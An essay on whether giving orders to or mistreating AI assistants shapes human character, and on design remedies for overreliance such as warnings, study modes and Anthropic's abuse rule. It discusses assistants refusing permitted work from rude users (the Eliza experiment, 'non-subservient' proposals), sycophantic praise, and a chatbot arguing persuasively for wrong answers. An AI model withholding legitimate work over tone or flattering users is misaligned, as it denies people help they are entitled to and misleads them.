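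Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue*, disputes the asymmetry between virtue and vice. He argues, among other things, that vice also takes practical wisdom, since someone who wants to harm a robot must know where it is vulnerable. This seems to stretch the term, because Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness at getting what one wants, and cruelty requires only cleverness.

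In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. They asked 146 adults in the United States to read short stories in which people treated robots anywhere from very badly to very well, and to rate how virtuous each person was. Ratings averaged about 3.1 out of 10 for the worst behaviour and 7.9 for the best, almost equally far from the scale's midpoint of 5.5. The researchers concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

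However, the researchers could not independently show that the kind acts were as kind as the cruel ones were cruel, so the balance may partly reflect which stories they chose. Answers to their three questions about whether the behaviour was morally permissible also agreed poorly with each other. Sparrow's main claim is that people should not see virtue in kindness to robots, and he could still defend it even if most people do.

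### Masters and servants

Some writers have thought that having someone to command is itself bad for character. Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime, argued this about slaveholders in *Notes on the State of Virginia* in the 1780s. He wrote that slaveholders' children watched their parents rage at slaves and imitated them with enslaved children. He thought that only a prodigy could be "nursed, educated, and daily exercised in tyranny" and keep their manners and morals intact. He added that slavery made masters idle, since few people will work if they can make someone else do it.

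The analogy with AI fails on the most important point, which is whether anyone is wronged. Enslaved people were persons, and slaveholders took their freedom, their labour and often their children. This was a terrible wrong whatever it did to the masters' character. Giving orders to a machine has no victim if the machine cannot be wronged.

The analogy is also psychologically weak. Slaveholders used violence and the threat of sale to overcome the resistance of people with wills of their own. An AI assistant rarely resists, so its user doesn't need to be cruel to make it obey. Jefferson's point about imitation may still apply, though. The philosopher Paula Sweeney quotes David Levy's view that people who treat humanlike, conscious robots badly set an example of how to treat other human beings. A child who hears a parent swear at a smart speaker may imitate it, even if the parent's own manners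 are too settled to change.

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel described a different kind of harm in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people struggle, each wanting the other to recognize them as free. One gives in to save their life and becomes the other's servant. The servant's recognition disappoints the master, because it means little coming from someone who is not free to withhold it. The master now only consumes what the servant makes, and so comes to depend on the servant. The servant learns self-control and skill by working on things, and sees the results of that work.

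Hegel's story of the master and servant partly fits AI. A sycophantic assistant's praise is worth little, for much the same reason the servant's recognition is. A user who has everything made for them also misses what they would learn by making things. But people who ask for a spreadsheet formula aren't usually seeking recognition, and the machine does not gain a sense of its own freedom by writing one.

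In *The tragedy of the master*, Coeckelbergh applies the story of master and slave to automation. He argues that remaining masters of machines is a greater problem for people than the enslavement by machines that they often fear. Masters become vulnerable because they rely on systems they could not replace, and alienated because they no longer deal with the world directly. Their lives also become more automated as they adapt to the machines. Coeckelbergh questions whether "master" and "slave" are the right terms for people and technology, but he thinks they are still useful for drawing attention to relations between people, such as who holds power over automated work and who loses a job because of it.

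Dependence of this kind is not a vice, since a person can be helpless without an assistant and still be generous and fair. Such dependence affects character mainly if people become patient, careful or brave partly by doing things for themselves.

### Treating machines as tools

The most direct reply to the argument is that commanding a machine should not resemble commanding a person, and that any resemblance is someone's mistake. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people design, own and control robots and should treat them as servants without thinking of them as persons. Her definition of a robot includes a digital assistant that listens and talks. She thinks servants are useful provided nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can serve without being a person.

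Bryson argues that the danger to people comes from making machines seem human. People have limited time and attention, so concern for a robot takes up time they could have given to a person. They may come to prefer robots because robots are less risky company: they can delete a robot's memory if they embarrass themselves in front of it, or turn it off when they are tired of it. Organisations can also avoid responsibility by speaking as if a machine had made a decision. Bryson compares this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, while ignoring the command that created the conditions there.

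Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, explains that she no longer uses her slogan about robots as slaves in talks. She had assumed that humans cannot be slaves, so she called robots slaves to stress that they are not human. She came to see that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, she described AI as an extension of people's own intelligence. This comparison suits her purpose better, because using a tool such as a calculator does not make people tyrannical.

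If Bryson is right, users should worry less about saying "please" and more about forgetting that they are talking to a machine. Her reply works well for people who see their assistant as a tool, but less well if people react to humanlike behaviour whatever they believe, as the participants who refused to destroy the toy dinosaurs seem to have done. The remedy would then have to include making machines seem less alive. Flattery, who defends the Kantian argument against most objections, similarly concludes that people who accept it have a reason to avoid building lifelike robots.

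Thinking of the assistant as a tool would not remove every risk. Someone who throws a hammer across the room is practising losing their temper, even though a hammer is nothing like a person. In an experiment with 600 students, Brad Bushman tested the idea that venting anger on an object is harmless. Students who hit a punching bag while thinking about a person who had insulted them became angrier, and later more aggressive towards that person, than students who sat quietly. This counts against the idea that shouting at a chatbot reduces anger, though it doesn't show that the students who hit the bag would have been harsher to anyone else.

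### Whether people keep machines and people apart

Actors play murderers, and boxers hit opponents whom they later embrace. If people can keep these roles separate from the rest of their lives, they may also be able to give orders to software all day without becoming bossy at home. Violent video games are the most studied case of this separation, since many people have spent thousands of hours attacking humanlike figures on a screen.

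Sparrow describes a decades-long dispute over whether violent media make people more violent. Many social psychologists think it obvious that they do, but many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence of this and stress that the spread of such media has had no clear effect on national rates of violent crime. According to Flattery, a 2020 review by the American Psychological Association linked violent games to more aggression and less empathy, while other research found no such link. No conclusive evidence shows that the games cause real violence, and no ethics board would let researchers run an experiment to test whether they lead to serious assaults.

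Simone Kühn and colleagues ran an experiment with roughly the design that research on giving orders needs. For two months, 77 adults played a violent video game every day, played a peaceful one every day, or played no game. The researchers found no significant change in aggression, empathy or a long list of other measures. With about 25 people in each group, they could have missed a small effect, but a large change in character looks unlikely.

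The comparison with games could overstate or understate the risk of giving orders to AI. Shooting someone is far worse than being curt, so if long practice at virtual killing does little to a player's character, typing "shorter" for years should do even less. On the other hand, typing "redo this" to an assistant is physically the same as typing it to a colleague, while pressing a button on a controller is nothing like firing a gun. Players also know that nothing in the game is real, whereas an order to an assistant gets real work done.

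Sparrow thinks imagined behaviour probably has some influence on real behaviour, since companies spend heavily on advertising that links their products with imagined pleasures. He also points out an inconsistency among people who work on social robots. If a robot can teach children skills that they then use with other people, behaviour with robots must sometimes carry over, and bad behaviour could too.

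Cruelty to animals may be a closer comparison than games, because animals and robots both have bodies and react visibly. Flattery reports substantial evidence that people who are violent to animals are more likely to be violent to people. But this may be because some people lack empathy for both animals and people, and researchers have not established that one kind of violence leads to the other. The comparison is much less useful for text assistants, which have no bodies and do not cry out in pain.

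### What giving orders teaches

Giving orders might also improve people. To get good work from an assistant on a difficult task, users have to decide what they want, explain it clearly, plan the steps and take responsibility for the result. Managers need the same skills, and many people never get to manage anyone. A student who directs an agent through a month-long project could learn a lot about planning.

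Aristotle, who defended slavery, thought directing slaves required little skill. In the *Politics* he wrote that a master only has to know how to order what the slave must know how to do, and that masters who could afford a steward left the job to him. Many everyday prompts to AI systems support this view. Users often ask for the whole product at once, and many don't state the action they want. If the assistant correctly guesses what they mean, they have no reason to become clearer.

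A trainee who gets a vague instruction may do the wrong thing or ask a question. Trainees also get tired, object and resign, so their managers have to learn tact and fairness. No experiment seems to have tested whether people who direct AI become better or worse at directing other people.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is more concerned that people may stop using moral skills, such as noticing that someone is upset or judging when to be frank. In her 2015 work on moral deskilling, she argues that these skills need practice just as technical ones do, and that practical wisdom develops from them. If machines take over the situations in which people used to practise, the skills may weaken or never mature. Her examples include military robots and care robots.

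Someone who has an AI assistant write every apology, condolence note and awkward refusal might still seem considerate in writing but struggle to find the right words in person. This could happen even if the machine doesn't seem human and the user gives it orders politely. A polite user who delegates every difficult message is more at risk than a rude one who delegates only spreadsheets.

Vallor thinks that technology can also improve moral skills. Someone might use an assistant to rehearse a hard conversation before having it, or to finish paperwork faster and spend the time saved with a sick relative. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked for explanations tended to learn more than those who only took the code. Similarly, people who ask an assistant to explain how to apologize might learn more than those who only have it write the apology. This would be harder to test, because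 researchers have no agreed way to score moral skill as they would a programming quiz.

### Which claims evidence could settle

Most of these arguments depend on facts about how people change, which researchers could investigate.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| What people repeatedly do forms their character | Whether people who take on a new role, such as managing staff, also change in the rest of their lives |
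| Orders to machines form the same dispositions as orders to people | Whether workers who write bluntly to an assistant for a year become curter with colleagues than workers who write politely |
| Suppressing sympathy for a machine hardens people | Whether people who repeatedly mistreat a robot that acts hurt respond less to human distress |
| Delegating difficult messages weakens moral skill | Whether people who stop writing their own apologies become worse at apologising in person |
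| Cruelty to a machine shows a vice even if it changes nothing | None directly, because this is a moral claim and surveys show only how many people agree |

Researchers would have to assign participants at random to give blunt or polite orders, since people who are already harsh are probably harsher to machines as well. They should also ask participants' colleagues and families about any change, because people who have become arrogant are unlikely to report it.

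If the blunt group were no curter after a year, that would be strong evidence against the argument from habit, at least for adults. It would not affect Vallor's argument, because both groups would have delegated the same work. The Oxford Internet Institute's trial will not settle this, because it tests AI use in general, not how people phrase their orders.

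## What designers do about these effects, and whether it works

Designers are already trying to prevent these effects, without waiting for year-long trials. Most of their remedies add a warning, a question or a refusal, which makes an assistant slightly less convenient. Researchers know most about remedies for overreliance, because they can count within one session how often people follow wrong advice.

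### Warnings about errors

Chatbots usually come with a small-print warning that they can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings protect people from AI errors. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples and judged whether each patient had a fictitious disease, which depended on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system made suggestions for the first 60 samples, and its only mistakes were to label healthy patients ill for some participants and ill patients healthy for others. Participants then judged 25 more samples alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

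| Experiment | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 read that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 read neither | Stressing the errors reduced wrong answers and later bias more than stressing the accuracy |
| 2 | 100 people read a general warning about AI errors and bias, and 98 did not | The warned group picked up less bias |
| 3 | 81 people had the AI and a warning, 84 had the AI without one, and 78 had a warning but no AI | The warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it |

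The two descriptions in the first experiment contain the same information, so the wording alone made a difference. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence that warnings help in general. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that people accepted less advice after reading about an AI's accuracy, but that the reduction was the same whether they read "20% error" or "80% accuracy".

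In the third experiment, people did best with no AI, which is unsurprising because people do the task well unaided and the AI kept making the same mistake. With a better AI, the warning could do harm. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right on 80 of them, and a warning makes them reject an extra 30% of its wrong answers and an extra 5% of its right ones. They gain six correct answers (30% of 20) and lose four (5% of 80). If the AI is right on 98 questions, they gain 0.6 and lose 4.9. As models improve, warnings have to become much more selective to be worth having, for instance by marking only the claims the system is least sure of.

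Participants also read the warning just before a short task. Someone who uses a chatbot daily sees the same line hundreds of times, mostly beneath good answers, and probably stops noticing it. Letting people see the AI fail early is more vivid than a warning, and Vicente and Matute cite studies in which this made people follow its advice less. But it can put people off using a system that would help them.

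### Explanations

An AI system can also give reasons for its advice so that users can spot bad reasoning. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and others in which they increased it. They also cite a review that found explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues suggest why in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They had 200 people judge prices with the help of an AI, and showed some of them which features had most influenced each of its estimates. They focused on cases where a person's first judgement was right and the AI was wrong. People who saw the explanations found the AI more transparent, which directly made them less likely to abandon a correct judgement. But it also made them think the AI was more competent and hold it more responsible for the decision, and people who thought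 this way abandoned correct judgements more often.

So explanations helped people in one way and misled them in another, rather than simply increasing overreliance. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects when the AI was right and the person was wrong, so the extra trust did not seem to help people correct their own mistakes. The evidence about trust is weaker than the rest because the researchers controlled who saw explanations but not who came to trust the AI, and people who trusted it may differ in other ways.

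A list of influential features is also very different from the reasons a chatbot gives. A chatbot can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, as the one in Shaw and Nave's experiments did when instructed to, and a reader who can't find a flaw in the argument may be more convinced than if the chatbot had given only the answer.

### Answering first

If people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, they have something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who used an AI to help them reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to make their own choice first and could then revise it. Others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. These designs, which the researchers call "cognitive forcing", reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They helped people who enjoy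 effortful thinking more than people who don't.

Participants disliked these designs, however, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most. A company that adopted one would risk losing users to a competitor that just gives the answer. Someone who makes 40 requests a day and spends 30 seconds attempting each one first would also lose 20 minutes a day, mostly on questions where the AI was right.

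Answering first should help most when people would otherwise ask the AI before finding out whether they need it, as many of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants seem to have done with the film questions. It doesn't guarantee that people will keep a correct answer, since the people Matschak and colleagues studied had formed a correct judgement and still gave it up. It could also make underreliance worse. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment already gave too much weight to their own information, and having to defend a first answer might make people cling to it.

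### Compulsory human review

Companies and governments can also require a person to check the output when a mistake would be costly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain AI recommendations, in areas such as law, medicine and credit, before anyone delivers them as advice or acts on them. The rule also covers advice to individuals on tax deductions, so it would apply to the bookkeeper who asked an assistant about a client's home office. She would have to take responsibility for the answer, know enough to evaluate it, and tell the client that AI helped produce it.

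This settles who is to blame for a mistake, but may not prevent one. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, errors in the AI's recommendations made diagnoses less accurate even though the AI-trained doctors were well qualified. The policy doesn't require reviewers to form a view before reading the AI's. Vicente and Matute similarly complain that legislation such as the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-impact areas, but lawmakers have not specified what adequate supervision consists of or what skills a supervisor needs.

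### Hints before answers

Several mainstream assistants now have optional modes that hold back the answer and take the learner through a problem in steps, using questions and hints. OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Google followed with Guided Learning for Gemini in August, and Anthropic offers learning modes for Claude.

The best evidence for this approach is the school trial in Turkey, where the tutoring version of GPT-4 neither raised nor lowered exam scores. That version had prepared solutions, which a general study mode lacks, although current models need them less.

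It is less clear that hints protect persistence. The hint users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment persisted as well as the control group, but they had chosen to ask for hints. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to an assistant that gives hints or one that gives answers, then counting how many problems each group skips after the assistant is removed.

Most people probably won't choose hints when an answer is one click away. In the same experiment, most people with an assistant mainly asked it for answers. Long before chatbots, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found that students using a geometry program with increasingly specific hints often clicked straight through to the last one, which nearly gave away the answer. Students can turn off ChatGPT's study mode, and at its launch OpenAI gave parents and teachers no way to lock it on. Good figures are hard to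 find on how many learners use such modes and how many leave them when they get stuck.

A study mode can still help someone who has already decided to learn, because the effort of switching it off gives them a moment to reconsider. But the modes are hard to evaluate, because students who turn them on are probably keener than those who don't, and would learn more with any tool.

Assistants could instead give the answer first and offer to explain it afterwards. This would take the user less effort, and the few programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who worked this way had the highest quiz scores. But a person who already has working code has little reason to accept the offer, so the method may depend on the same motivation as study modes.

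### Developers' rules on reliance

AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and some of the rules concern dependence. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to foster reliance that is against a person's real interests. The constitution accepts reliance that the person would endorse "on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it.

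OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2025 the company added a section, "Respect real-world ties", under which its models should support users' connections with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This addresses the situation of a lonely student better than that of a junior accountant who asks an assistant her questions instead of a colleague. She may be losing touch with the people around her even though she doesn't rely on the assistant emotionally.

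Anthropic's test is broader because it applies to practical help as well as emotional support. Some cases are easy to settle. A baker who asks for the same spreadsheet formula every month, and has never wanted to learn spreadsheets, would presumably say on reflection that she was happy to rely on the assistant. Teaching her the formula against her wishes would waste her time.

Other cases are much harder, such as that of a programmer in his first job who has an agent write all his code. He meets his deadlines and says he is content. In five years he might be glad he learned to direct agents early, or regret that he can't find a fault the agent has missed. The outcome depends partly on how good the agents become, which he can't discover by reflecting. His habits may also affect his verdict, because someone who has never enjoyed solving a difficult problem unaided may not realize what he has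 missed.

The assistant is even less able to judge, since it may see only one conversation and has to guess what the person would think after reflecting. It can't infer this from the user's approval, which in Sharma and colleagues' study was above average even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Asking "Do you want to learn how to do this, or just get it done?" would help in some cases, but users would soon find the question irritating if the assistant asked it every time.

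These documents describe what the companies intend, and are not evidence that anyone depends less on AI as a result. Testing that would require following two groups for months, one using models trained with such rules and one using models trained without them.

### Rewards for saying "please"

In 2018, after parents complained that voice assistants were teaching children to bark orders, Amazon and Google added features that rewarded politeness. When a child said "please", the assistant thanked the child for asking nicely. Families could choose whether to turn on Google's version, called Pretty Please.

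If practice forms manners, praising children for saying "please" to a smart speaker should help a little, though no published trial seems to have tested whether it makes them politer to people. A habit learned from a device may not become part of their ordinary manners, since the children who tried "bungo" on their parents mostly did so as a joke. Children might also just learn that "please" earns praise from a speaker, when people don't usually praise them for it.

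A stricter approach is to refuse rude requests. Michael Bonfert and colleagues tried this in 2018 in a very small experiment with 20 adults and a fictional voice assistant called Eliza, which rejected impolite commands from some of them. Most of those people gave in and said "please" significantly more often. Afterwards, many denied that Eliza was entitled to politeness, and criticised its attitude or its refusal to help. The researchers did not find out how the participants then spoke to other people.

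### The rule against abusing Claude

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's policy has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule appears under a heading that also covers bullying people and glorifying animal cruelty. Anthropic says it applies only to extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose" (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026). Users may still express ordinary frustration, push back, write dark fiction and do research on the models.

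Enforcement relies mainly on the ability to end a conversation, which Anthropic gave some Claude models in August 2025. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude should use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks. Claude should not use it if someone might be about to harm themselves or others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) points out that the user can then start another conversation. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) observes that the company has not explicitly mentioned bans for abusive users. However, it reserves a general right to suspend or terminate the access of anyone who breaks the policy.

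The company's stated reasons mostly concern the model. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Anthropic said it gave the models the ability to end conversations mainly as part of its work on potential AI welfare. It was "highly uncertain" whether Claude had moral status (whether Claude's interests matter for their own sake) and wanted easily implemented ways to reduce the risk of harm in case they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic described as apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. The company presented the 2026 rule as consistent with this earlier step.

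SmarterArticles considers two other possible beneficiaries: users, whose habits might suffer, and the people they later deal with. The exemptions suggest that neither was the main concern. If practice forms character, frequent contempt over ordinary mistakes should matter more than rare deliberate torment, but the rule allows everyday swearing. But a rule meant only to protect the model might be expected to restrict research and dark fiction too, since their purpose wouldn't make any experience the model has less unpleasant. Anthropic appears to have weighed possible harm to the model against the value of such uses.

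The rule could still benefit users by accident. Gu and colleagues worry that conversations with AI have no consequences, and having the assistant leave is a mild one. But very few users are likely to encounter it, because even rude conversations are rare, and sustained cruelty for no reason must be much rarer. The rule doesn't cover curt orders, such as those of a manager who types "shorter" all morning.

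### Less subservient assistants

Gu and colleagues propose that assistants keep a neutral, "non-subservient" stance even when users give blunt commands. An assistant would answer a demeaning prompt calmly but assertively, and tell users when a request is uncivil. It would be respectful without flattering them. It would also make clear that it is a machine, for example by having a voice that does not sound human. Gu and colleagues want to protect users' habits rather than the AI's feelings, and they see no intrinsic value in being polite to a machine.

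Parts of the proposal may work against each other. An artificial voice makes an assistant seem less like a person, but objecting to demeaning language makes it behave more like one. If carryover comes from practice or from contrast with a perfectly compliant helper, some resistance might help. Harrell and Traeger offer weak evidence for this, since people who had played with a bot that retaliated were later at least as cooperative as those whose bot always gave in. If carryover comes from assimilation, an assistant that appears to stand up for itself might make the problem worse. Bryson would presumably object that such an assistant encourages people to mistake a tool for a person.

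Gu and colleagues accept that their proposal might have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one. To test this, they suggest releasing some models tuned to defer and others tuned to be respectful but not subservient, then measuring how each kind of model's users treat other people. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

Even if teaching users manners worked, many would call it paternalistic. An adult who pays for a writing tool has not asked for such lessons. Several of Bonfert and colleagues' participants reacted this way to Eliza. It would also burden people more if they write tersely because they are dyslexic, in pain or working in a second language. And a company in one country would be deciding what counts as civil in all the others.

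A defender could reply that an assistant has to have some manner, and that flattery is no more neutral than reserve. Removing unearned praise doesn't take away anything users need for their work. The defender could also argue that the concern is partly for the trainee who receives the curt email, and that even John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, thought preventing harm to others was a good reason to interfere. But that argument needs evidence that ordinary commands lead to harm to others, which is still missing.

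The objection is also weaker when users choose the restriction. A student who turns on a study mode is restricting only herself, in case she gets impatient later, and parents who turn on Pretty Please are making an ordinary parental decision. The objection is strongest against an assistant that withholds work from an adult until they ask nicely, because that definitely inconveniences the user to prevent a harm that no one has yet measured.
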